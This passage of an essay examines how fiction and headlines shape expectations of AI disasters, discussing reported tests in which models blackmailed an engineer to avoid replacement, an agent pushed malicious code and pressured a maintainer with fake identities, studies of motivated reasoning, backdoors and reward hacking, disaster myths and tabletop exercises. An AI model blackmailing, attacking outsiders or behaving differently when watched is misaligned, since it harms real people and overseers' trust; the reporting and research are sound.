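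A month later, for *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic ran a version of the scenario on models from several companies. Leading models from five of them chose blackmail in 79 to 96 percent of runs. Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 55 percent of runs when it stated that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it stated that it was in a test. A model's statements are uncertain evidence of how it arrived at an action, but if Opus 4 had been playing along with a story, as the sceptics suggested, it should have been at least as willing to blackmail when it recognised the story as one.

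A reader who saw only the headline about this test might think Claude was blackmailing its customers, while one who heard that the company was invented might think there was nothing to fix. A real incident has since made the test harder to dismiss. According to Anthropic, a volunteer software project turned down an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on the man who had rejected it to make him change his mind.

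### The test of Mythos 5

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing whether AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent went outside the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who approved the project's changes. That person refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

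The institute asked people to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance", and described its own part in it. Its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Some of the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution, which made the task nearly impossible. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the runs.

Several news organisations used the old fictional script in their headlines, including TechSpot in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*. The headline of Dunton (2026), *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, is sober, but the line beneath it also describes the models as having gone rogue. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* gives the two companies equal prominence, though OpenAI's model took only two of the 19 actions, both in a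 single run.

"Rogue" is misleading because it suggests that the agent abandoned its mission. According to UK AISI, it did all this to complete its assigned task. The testers had left the internet connection open, so the agent did not break out of its secure environment, as machines in films usually do. The word also leaves out the people who ran the test, whose decisions are easier to change than anything else in the incident.

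A single script can make different incidents look alike. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported cases of models attacking outside systems during tests. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had grouped these cases together despite their different causes. OpenAI's agents escaped containment, Anthropic and Meta accidentally connected theirs to the internet, and UK AISI gave the models it tested internet access on purpose. These causes need different fixes, although Martin thought all the testers had failed to monitor their models.

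The articles were mostly better than their headlines. Engadget reported that the institute had no clear sign of such behaviour outside tests, and The Record quoted the request for caution. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) explained the internet access and the missing filters, and said the institute didn't yet know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. These few articles can't show how the press as a whole covered the story, but people who read beyond the headlines learned far more than readers in 2017 did about Facebook's bots.

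### Whether Mythos 5 showed no mercy

On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had done this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports the institute's experiments, all run in simulation. The researchers edited the model's summary of its work so far, then restarted the task from just before the attack. They made up to 16 edits, which added evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With enough of these edits, the model usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

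Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 had gone outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic also replayed the worst case from different points. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises the results:

| Point at which the replay began | Left as it was | With a reminder in the transcript |
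|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Began the attack in 83% of replays | Began it in 13%, after a note that real people might come to harm |
| During the attack | Stopped in 2% of replays | Stopped in 5%, after evidence that the developers were real |

Thinking about harm made a large difference before the attack but almost none afterwards. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up "momentum". If so, the best time for a monitor to step in is while the model is still choosing its approach.

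Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) covers these findings. The headline casts the model as a villain who hears a plea and ignores it. The article itself notes that not every trial involved the model receiving a warning and then carrying on, since the researchers asked about harm separately from the task. The headline is still partly fair, because in the institute's replays the model had the evidence in front of it when it attacked.

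The word "mercy" still misleads readers about the fault. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models often attacked without mentioning possible harm. When they asked Mythos 5 whether its target was real, it often gave bad reasons for believing that the person was simulated, but never gave clearly bad reasons for believing that the person was real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they concede that they don't know enough about the model's training to be sure. Someone monitoring the model's reasoning for cruelty would probably miss this fault, because an excuse can look harmless.

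Most fiction would also be a poor guide to why the newer models behaved better, which is the hardest question about them. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. *Ex Machina* is a more useful comparison here than *The Terminator*, because Ava behaves well for as long as the programmer is assessing her. A reporter who used it would have to add that nobody has shown these models are hiding a plan.

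### Do models follow scripts too?

Mythos 5 matched its situation to a familiar plot, much as a hurried reporter might. The plot was the staged hacking exercise, in which designers plant every clue and character. The model mistook a real developer for a planted "persona", partly because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although real developers use such assistants all the time. UK AISI's instructions did not identify the developer as part of the exercise, so the model introduced this error itself. In separate incidents that Anthropic reported in September, the error began with people, because the instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation.

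The script in this case came from security training, not science fiction. But language models also learn from text that includes *Frankenstein*, summaries of the *Terminator* films, and news reports about Sydney. In 2024 Roose reported that other companies' chatbots had become oddly hostile to him. One from Meta ended a rant with "I hate Kevin Roose". He suspected that they had learned from the coverage of his conversation with Sydney. This is an anecdote, and some users may have been trying to get a quotable reply, but it suggests that if models learn how an AI behaves from stories about AI, a warning could help cause what it predicts. That would be the reverse of Brin's self-preventing prophecy.

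Jan Betley and colleagues came close to demonstrating such a script in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). They gave a model extra training on the protective aims of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, when the first film was released and mostly takes place, it adopted the murderous aims of the first film's Terminator. Those aims weren't in the extra training, so the model must have drawn on what it already knew about the plot. This is strong evidence that a model can act out a story from a small cue. However, the researchers had deliberately trained it to play a Terminator, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models do this by themselves.

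In an earlier experiment, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents about cheating (*Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, 2025). Some documents said that Claude often games its tests to get a high score, and others said that it rarely does. None contained an example to copy. A model trained on the first kind became more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests it was supposed to pass. Further standard training removed the most serious of these behaviors, but some of the milder effects remained.

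The most direct test is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice and colleagues. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. Tice and colleagues trained their own models from the beginning, whereas most experiments start with a finished one. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and only the text about AI in the training data varied between models. The researchers then described situations to each model and had it choose between an acceptable action and one that served the AI at people's expense.

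| What the model read about AI | Bad choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text from the internet | 45% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus extra documents about AI misbehaving | 51% |
| Ordinary text plus extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% |

The extra stories of misbehaviour made things only slightly worse, perhaps because the internet already contains so many. Adding examples of good behaviour had a far larger effect, and worked better than removing all discussion of AI. This suggests that adding such examples is a more promising approach for companies worried about their training data than censoring it, and that nobody needs to stop writing about dangerous machines. Companies would presumably also prefer to keep text about AI risk, since a model that has never read any would be of little use to safety researchers.

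Tice's models were small by the standards of 2026, and they chose from written options instead of carrying out long tasks, where Mythos 5 went wrong. Mythos 5 answered questions about harm correctly and then carried out an attack, which is a good reason not to rely on questions alone. The differences between Tice's models also shrank, but did not vanish, after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The added documents were synthetic and covered AI conduct in general, so the experiment can't separate the influence of novels from that of news reports or safety papers.

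Nobody has shown that fiction caused Opus 4's blackmail or Mythos 5's attack. UK AISI suspects that Mythos 5's attack came from training that rewarded finishing the task, which could produce such behavior even in a model trained on no stories about robots.

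## Preparing for the wrong disaster

An engineer who had learned about AI from films might have looked for the wrong danger in Mythos 5, checking it for resentment and finding none. A story that prepares people for an unlikely disaster can leave them worse off if it draws money and attention away from a more likely one.

### Why dramatic dangers seem likely

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. In one study, they asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appeared more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words that begin with K are easier to think of, and 105 people chose the first position for most of the letters.

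Judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind usually works, because common things tend to be easy to remember. It fails when things are memorable for other reasons. *Availability*, on Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study in which people thought murder caused more deaths than suicide, although suicide was twice as frequent. One likely reason is that people talk more about murders.

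When an event has never happened, people can't judge how likely it is by counting past cases. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people instead imagine a story leading up to the event, and think it likely if the story is convincing. A compelling story can also keep them from thinking of others. Tversky and Kahneman added that many readers must have felt an accidental nuclear war was more likely after seeing a film about one. They were appealing to readers' own experience, as none of their experiments used films.

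Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that writers choose dangers that make good plots, so if fiction influences what people find realistic, they will overrate those dangers and underrate dull ones. He called this error good-story bias. His example of a dull danger was humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and no successor. Even *On the Beach*, in which everyone dies, follows its characters through the months they spend waiting for the fallout.

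Bostrom advised people who suspect themselves of this bias to raise their estimates of boring dangers and lower their estimates of exciting ones. The advice gives the direction of the adjustment but not its size. Being boring doesn't make a danger more likely, so following the advice would worsen the estimates of someone whom fiction hadn't influenced. Bostrom made the argument conditionally and called the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

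Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a different mistake in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, a 2007 essay on the website Read the Sequences. He argued that people treat films as historical cases. When he asked them to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they objected that this had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They didn't believe the film, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date its sequel gives for the war. But they reasoned from it as they might from a real event, such as the fall of an Italian city-state.

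Yudkowsky caught himself doing the same. Someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that connecting brains to computers would not make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about the abilities of a fictional character.

He also pointed out that a novelist can't write "I don't know" where a detail should go. A novelist has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can give several with a probability for each. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in capsules. People who start by asking whether this will happen have skipped the question of why they should consider that future rather than any of countless others.

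A viewer of *Colossus* could make any one of these mistakes without the others. If she thinks a computer is likely to seize nuclear weapons because she can easily picture it, she is relying on availability, and a vivid news report could have misled her in the same way. Good-story bias comes from all the films she has seen, in which machines often seize power but clerks never gradually stop checking a computer's work. If she argues that two defence computers would join forces because the ones in the film did, she is generalising from fictional evidence, even if she thinks the event very unlikely. Better statistics might correct her estimate of the odds, but to support her claim about the two computers she needs a reason that doesn't depend on the film.

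Real experience can mislead people too, usually by making them too calm. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by Robert Kates, which found that flood-plain managers treated recent floods as the upper limit of the losses to worry about. Yudkowsky (2008) argues that experience of small hazards generally has this effect, and that people may underrate the risk of extinction because humanity has never been through one. The Budapest students who had used chatbots relied less on films, but someone who knows AI only as a chatbot that makes mistakes in recipes may similarly underestimate how bad things can get.

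### Panic and looting

Disaster films are the best-documented example of stories that teach people to expect the wrong thing. The sociologist Lee Clarke criticizes films such as *Independence Day* and *Armageddon* for showing people climbing over friends and strangers to save themselves. He writes that nearly fifty years of research shows that people rarely panic, and that even very frightened people may risk their lives to help others.

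*Common Misconceptions about Disasters* reports that the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance. People usually panic only when four conditions coincide: they believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the ways out seem to be closing, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. A screenwriter can easily put all four in a scene, but they seldom occur together in real disasters.

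*Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities*, by the disaster research pioneer E. L. Quarantelli, examines six common beliefs about disasters, including that people panic, that survivors loot, that they wait passively for help, and that people with emergency duties abandon them. Researchers who went to disaster sites in the early 1950s found little or no support for any of the six.

It is less certain that films created these beliefs. American officials were wondering in the late 1940s whether the public would panic after a nuclear attack, long before the films Clarke mentions. Quarantelli (1980), in *The Study Of Disaster Movies*, called for systematic research into how people make and watch such films, but little has been done. In 2000, researchers checked eleven Hollywood disaster films for five common myths and concluded that the films' message was often inconsistent. A 2023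 study of 121 people examined whether a disaster film changed what they expected of survivors, and its statistically significant results concerned looting. The sample was small, and events in the news may have affected the answers.

There is better evidence that the beliefs do harm, whatever their origin. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans at the end of August 2005. In *Metaphors Matter*, Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski (2006) analysed how three newspapers covered the hurricane and the two weeks after it. Reporters described armed gangs taking over the city and soon compared it to a war zone. Stories of multiple murders and child rape in the Superdome, a stadium where thousands had taken shelter, later proved groundless.

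Within three days of the hurricane, the governor and the mayor had acted on these reports by ordering public safety officers to pursue lawbreakers instead of concentrating on saving lives. According to *Disaster Mythology and Availability Cascades* (Sun, 2013), the mayor moved 1,500 police officers from search and rescue to anti-looting patrols. Officials also withheld food and water from the shelters until they had assembled large military escorts against the gangs they expected. Tierney and colleagues conclude that the change of orders directly affected stranded people's chances of survival, though how many people died as a result is hard to estimate.

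Tierney and colleagues mainly blame the news media. They think the reports made such a strong impression partly because audiences had already seen survivors behave that way in films. Sun gives films a larger role, arguing that they make violence easy to call to mind. She then uses the idea of an "availability cascade", from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran, in which people who can't check a rumour accept it because others seem to, and each repetition makes it easier to recall and believe. A resident who sees a neighbour's sign threatening to shoot looters may reasonably assume there are looters nearby.

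A myth can influence even officials who know it is false. During Hurricane Gilbert, one city's emergency manager knew that looting was rare but took very public precautions against it so that residents would feel they could safely leave their homes. This was probably sensible, because people ignore evacuation warnings to guard their property. But his precautions also gave residents another reason to expect looters.

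It would also be a mistake to assume that survivors never loot. After Hurricane Hugo in 1989, people looted on a large scale on the Caribbean island of St. Croix. The storm had destroyed most of the buildings and disabled the government, and nobody knew when help would come. Tierney and colleagues think New Orleans may have been similar in many ways, and in early 2006 they wrote that there was no solid data on how much looting had taken place there. The officials' clearest mistake was to move rescuers because of reports they hadn't checked. They may not have checked because the reports matched what everyone expected.

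### The dangers AI films leave out

People watching for looters after the flood could still notice the victims, because both were in the same city. The dangers of AI would appear in different places, so someone watching for a revolt could miss the other dangers entirely.

| | Machine revolt | Misuse | Slow loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A possible early sign | A system hides what it is doing | Someone asks for help with a weapon | Staff stop checking an AI system's decisions |
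| Who could act | The company running the system | AI companies, police and health agencies | Voters, legislators and employers |
| What might help | Close monitoring and a shutdown procedure that works | Blocked requests, secure networks and early detection of outbreaks | Human control of important decisions, and political power that doesn't depend on people's work |

The emergency shutdown illustrates the problem. It might stop a system that had turned on its operators, but it would do nothing about a criminal group running a stolen model on its own computers. In the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the shutdown could work perfectly and nobody would want to use it, because each firm would lose business by switching off its AI while its competitors kept theirs. There might also be no day when anyone had reason to sound the alarm, since even a bank's decision to replace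 its last human loan officer would probably be a routine business decision.

Good-story bias explains fairly well why films neglect this danger, which has no villain and no climax. Writers can still make a story of it, however. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and depend on a vast machine that they have forgotten how to repair. The animated film *WALL-E* (2008), a worldwide hit, shows humans so used to being served by robots that they can barely walk. But even its makers added a machine revolt, in which the ship's autopilot mutinies against the captain.

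The same bias doesn't explain why fiction neglects the misuse of AI. A terrorist with a virus makes a good villain, as in *12 Monkeys* (1995), and audiences have seen many of them. Perhaps writers who put an AI in a film feel that the AI itself should be the villain. Viewers may therefore be familiar with bioterrorism but not consider that AI could make it easier.

Walton, in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, finds a similar gap in recent short stories. Nearly all the AI now changing medicine, policing and finance learns statistical patterns from data, but most writers still ask whether a machine can feel, love or rebel. Hugh Howey's story "Machine Learning" (2018), despite its title, is about robots who build a space elevator and move towards an uprising. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), a scientist wants to open the brain of Klara, the robot narrator,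 to learn how it works. Walton observes that Klara can explain herself quite well, whereas real models are hard to understand because their workings don't translate easily into reasons.

Walton mainly argues that many of AI's harms have no good human equivalent, so writers can't convey them through a humanlike machine. Examples include surveillance, biased automated decisions, and organisations that forget how to do work they have handed to AI. A story that presents such harms as an uprising also hides that they fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Walton discusses selected stories and doesn't measure how common each theme is, but the argument also fits the best-known AI films.

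Jennifer Chubb, Darren Reed and Peter Cowling interviewed scholars from several disciplines about the AI stories they thought were missing. The researchers say the dominant stories either present AI as a threat or promise that technology will fix everything. The scholars wanted stories about what AI can really do and how people live with it from day to day, and one spoke of a "story crisis". Their opinions are a useful guide to which stories are missing, but they can't show that the public would understand AI better if someone told those stories.

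### What a misdirected budget costs

Defenders of disaster fiction can reply that a misleading story may still do good if it persuades people to spend more on safety overall. An example with invented numbers shows when this would be true. Suppose two dangers would do equal harm, but the dramatic one has a probability of 0.2 and the dull one 0.4. Spending an amount *s* on either brings a benefit equal to its probability times √*s*, so four times the money does only twice as much good.

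A government with a budget *B* does best when an extra dollar would do as much good against one danger as against the other. The benefit of an extra dollar is the probability divided by 2√*s*. If *x* goes to the dramatic danger and *y* to the dull one, then 0.2/√*x* must equal 0.4/√*y*, so *y* is four times *x*. The best split is 20 percent of the budget for the dramatic danger and 80 percent for the dull one.

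| Share for the dramatic danger | Share for the dull danger | Total benefit | Budget needed to match the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.447√*B* | *B* |
| 50% | 50% | 0.424√*B* | 1.11*B* |
| 80% | 20% | 0.358√*B* | 1.56*B* |
| 100% | 0% | 0.200√*B* | 5*B* |

If films lead the government to reverse the best split of its budget, it loses a fifth of the benefit, which it can make up by spending about 56 percent more. A film that misdirects the money but raises the budget by more than 56 percent leaves people safer than they would have been without it. If the film leads the government to ignore the dull danger completely, though, the budget has to be five times as large to make up the loss.

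The reply's arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the budget grows. New Orleans had a fixed number of police officers that week, so fear of looting could only move them from one job to another. The extra money also has to come from something less valuable. Sun describes the same problem in politics, where legislators may use the public's brief attention after a disaster to pass unnecessary laws against looting instead of measures that would reduce the damage next time. Nobody has measured how much AI fiction has added to safety spending or changed how people divide it.

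A real government can't look up the probabilities either. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments guests made about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on the current state of the technology and agree that human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will gain new abilities and whether people could recover from its failures.

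Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but their disagreement makes it risky to say with confidence which disaster is the wrong one to prepare for. The machine revolt may be the likelier danger, in which case the films would have drawn attention to the right disaster. In the invented example, an even split loses only about 5 percent of the possible benefit, and it would lose the same if the two probabilities were swapped. This suggests that a government that doesn't know which danger is greater can do reasonably well if it prepares for both.

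### When preparation transfers

Preparations for one disaster often help in another. In May 2011, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published advice on surviving a zombie outbreak, which drew so many visitors that the website crashed. The advice told families to store water, food and medicine, choose a meeting place and plan an evacuation route, all of which would also help in a hurricane. This overlap may also explain why fans of films about social collapse felt more prepared for Covid-19, if they really were.

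Julia Fraustino and Liang Ma later ran an experiment in which people who read a humorous zombie message were less inclined to prepare than people who read a serious one. The CDC faced the same kind of trade-off as the government in the budget example, because a serious message might have persuaded a larger share of its readers but reached far fewer people. To decide which message was better, the agency would have needed to know how many people in each audience packed a kit.

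Films can pass on usable safety advice without help from an agency. In *Natural Disaster Films*, Seipel (2017) studied viewers of *San Andreas*, a 2015 film about a huge earthquake. Most of the safety techniques in the film match professional advice, but a few are misleading. Viewers were inclined to copy the characters as long as they expected a good outcome, so they may have picked up the misleading techniques too.

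Of the preparations for AI catastrophe, defences against biological misuse probably transfer best to other disasters. Bostrom noted that measures for containing ordinary epidemics, such as monitoring disease, stockpiling drugs and rehearsing quarantine, would also reduce the danger from an engineered one. A health agency can detect a virus without knowing whether AI helped to make it.

Transfer fails when the right response to one danger is the wrong response to another. A family that shelters in the cellar during a tornado should not do so during a flood. A government that feared a machine revolt might confine the most powerful AI to one guarded laboratory under a few trusted officials. This would make it harder for the system to escape, but it would also give those officials enormous power over everyone else, and the public would lose influence sooner.

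Transfer also fails when a plan takes effect only after someone declares an emergency, as many emergency plans do, and no one ever declares one. A law that let ministers take control of AI companies in a crisis might work well if a system escaped suddenly. It would be useless against a loss of human influence spread over twenty years, because no single week would be much worse than the one before.

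Some preparations would help against all three dangers. If a hospital's staff could run it for a week without AI, they could shut down a system that misbehaved, and could keep treating patients if criminals attacked the hospital's computers. Managers would also still need the staff, which would give the staff some say in how the hospital works. But the hospital would have to pay for regular practice, and if it competed with cheaper hospitals, it would be under pressure to stop.

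## Tabletop exercises and commissioned fiction

A hospital can practise working without AI for a day, but a government cannot switch off a country's power grid to test its ministers, so officials practise such decisions in tabletop exercises. These are structured games in which participants play decision-makers in an unfolding crisis. Some armed forces also commission stories about future wars, mainly for officers and planners. Both are closer to rehearsal than films are, because players in an exercise have to make decisions, and commissioned stories at least go to people whose job is to plan.

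### Twenty-six dead in Los Angeles

RAND, an American research organisation, has run a series of exercises on AI crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one exercise, Robot Insurgency. The exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. The players act as the president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads their meeting.

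In the first turn, an expert tells the players about a huge cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. The players can question the expert, but they have to advise the president without finding out who is responsible.

This missing fact matters because the possible responses conflict. If China was responsible, players wanted to mobilise quickly to stop it from acting against Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both at once, though some measures, such as protecting critical infrastructure, made sense in either case.

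The second turn takes place a week later in the story. The players learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and have begun taking over factories. They advise the president again, and the facilitator asks them to reconsider what they recommended in the first turn. In some runs they also discuss what the government could have done beforehand. RAND's analysts then compare notes from all the runs.

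The players discovered they had no plan for finding and shutting down infected systems. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing, and in one run they realised the AI would probably have compromised the phone networks they were relying on. A good drill should expose faults like these. Players also wanted to understand the AI's psychology. That could be useful, but judging by Mythos 5's attack, the motive might simply be to finish a task.

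Most of the players would not make these decisions in a real crisis. Current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest. The last run came closest to a rehearsal because all 11 players had worked in government, but some had already left.

### Games about the race to build AI

Intelligence Rising covers the years before a crisis. It grew out of a role-play that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies, which it can invent, and decides which AI research to pursue. Teams commit before they know what the others have chosen, and they can keep their choices secret.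 The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes using a die.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris in which the American team blocked all exports of computer chips to China. The moderator told the team that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. That was the moderator's own judgement, and nobody knows what a real ban would do. Players may therefore learn the moderator's theory of world politics, whether or not it is right.

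Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between rivals. Teams often stole each other's AI models, and some players discovered near the end that poor security had wasted all their earlier work. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the games' developers also warned that companies tended to stress safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally.

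Some of these lessons partly repeat the designers' assumptions. In most games, for instance, companies moved faster than governments could regulate them, but the designers had built the game so that this would happen unless governments acted early. They also made AI advance faster than they expected it to, to jolt the players, but that pace turned out to be surprisingly close to what happened.

The AI Futures Project runs a game based on *AI 2027*. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes playing it with about a dozen people. One played the president, and another played everyone who works on AI safety. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler played the AI, and a roll of the dice decided its values. His character would protect itself even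 when that meant wronging humanity, though it wasn't evil.

*AI 2027* gives readers only two endings, but Adler's group could reach another. Adler played the AI and, as he points out, was limited by his own intelligence, so the other players faced a much weaker opponent than the forecast describes. A game that unfolds like the story is also poor evidence for the forecast, because *AI 2027* drew partly on earlier exercises and now sets the game's pace.

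### Governments and companies at the table

In June 2024 CISA, the American agency that helps protect civilian networks, held the federal government's first exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours working out how their organisations would share information.

Later exercises have involved more powerful people. In July 2026, members of Congress played a war game in which suspected Chinese hackers attacked American ports and railways during a crisis over Taiwan (Defense One, 2026). They had to decide which networks to defend first. Reporters had to leave the room so that the players could speak frankly, which probably improved the rehearsal but made it harder for outsiders to assess.

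In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using an invented AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost the influence it had over the first one.

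The officials' main difficulty was that nobody had agreed beforehand when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was.

None of these exercises dealt mainly with a slow loss of human influence. A game with two turns suits a sudden emergency, but it would be hard in one afternoon to make players feel the effects of twenty years of small decisions.

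Preparation may also benefit one group at the expense of another. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at leading AI companies have been planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or power. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning concentrates on educating members of Congress, and executives hope to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. This might lead to better laws, but it would not help restore those services.

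The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes an exercise meant to speed up the army's own use of AI agents, so not every AI exercise is about the dangers of AI.

### Stories written for planners

In 2020, the French defence ministry announced the members of Red Team Défense, a group of about ten science fiction writers and artists who worked with military staff and scientists to imagine threats between 2030 and 2060. In one story, people live in separate digital realities, and soldiers have to evacuate a city whose inhabitants can't agree on what is happening. The ministry published some of the stories and kept others secret. The stories were meant for the ministry's own planners, but it is hard to find a public decision that anyone has traced to a particular one. The secrecy may hide successes or failures.

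At Arizona State University, the futurist Brian David Johnson developed threatcasting, often in partnership with the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. Soldiers, officials, academics and people from industry listen to experts, then split into small groups. Each group invents a person living about ten years in the future and describes how a threat affects her. They work backwards from there, listing what defenders could do to stop the threat and which events outside their control would show it was coming. One of the resulting reports, *The New Dogs of War* (2017), dealt with AI used as a weapon.

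This method is much like the one the 9/11 Commission recommended, and it gives participants more to do than reading would. They practise looking for warning signs, but not responding to an attack. The Army Cyber Institute also had artists turn some of the imagined threats into comics for soldiers, who read the stories without having to invent them. The reports recommend actions, but these recommendations don't show that anyone acted.

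The American writers P. W. Singer and August Cole call their work "useful fiction". Their novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015) describes a war in which China has sabotaged the microchips in American weapons. Its hundreds of endnotes let sceptical officers check which technologies are real. This is a considerable advantage over most disaster fiction, but the notes are not evidence that a war would unfold as it does in the plot. Military leaders put the book on reading lists, and in 2023 Britain's defence laboratory published a collection of stories it had commissioned from the two writers.

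Ghost Fleet Overlord, a Pentagon programme to develop crewless ships, is the best-known sign of the novel *Ghost Fleet*'s influence, but the shared name is weak evidence. People already called the navy's mothballed ships the "ghost fleet", and the Pentagon had been developing crewless ships for years.

### What disaster training achieves

Researchers have studied disaster training for nurses much more closely than AI exercises. *Training Nurses for Disasters* (Nikitara, Kalu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that training generally improved nurses' knowledge, skills and confidence. In a randomised trial of 100 nurses in Taiwan, a two-day course improved their readiness for up to 12 weeks. By contrast, viewers of *The Age of Stupid* had, on average, lost their gains in motivation after about that long. Another study compared a simulated bioterrorist attack with an ordinary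 workshop. All 40 students improved, but those in the simulation remembered more and had better practical skills.

Gains in confidence are less reassuring, because a confident nurse can still make the wrong decision. After one course in Turkey, the share of students who felt confident rose from 23 to 88 percent. Most of the 19 studies did not randomly assign people to training, and they typically tested people before and after a course, not in a disaster.

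According to *Reframing disaster simulation as a translational systems intervention* (Khorram-Manesh and Carlström, 2026), many disaster exercises assume that buildings are intact, enough staff have turned up and everyone knows who is in charge. They often end once the first rush of patients is over, so nobody practises making decisions after three days without proper sleep. Organisers tend to measure whether participants completed their tasks rather than whether the whole system coped, and the lessons don't consistently lead to changes in the organisation's plans. Khorram-Manesh and Carlström compared the designs of two training systems, so their study can't show how many patients these gaps harm.

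Hurricane Katrina provided a rare test of an exercise against the real event. In July 2004, thirteen months before the storm, officials in Louisiana spent several days responding to "Hurricane Pam", an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans. Congressional investigators later found that some of the resulting plans, including those for medical care and rescue by boat, had been useful. The exercise had also correctly identified the danger to people who had no cars. But officials had not finished planning how to move them when Katrina struck, partly because money for follow-up work was delayed, and some of them died.

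### Effects beyond the players' impressions

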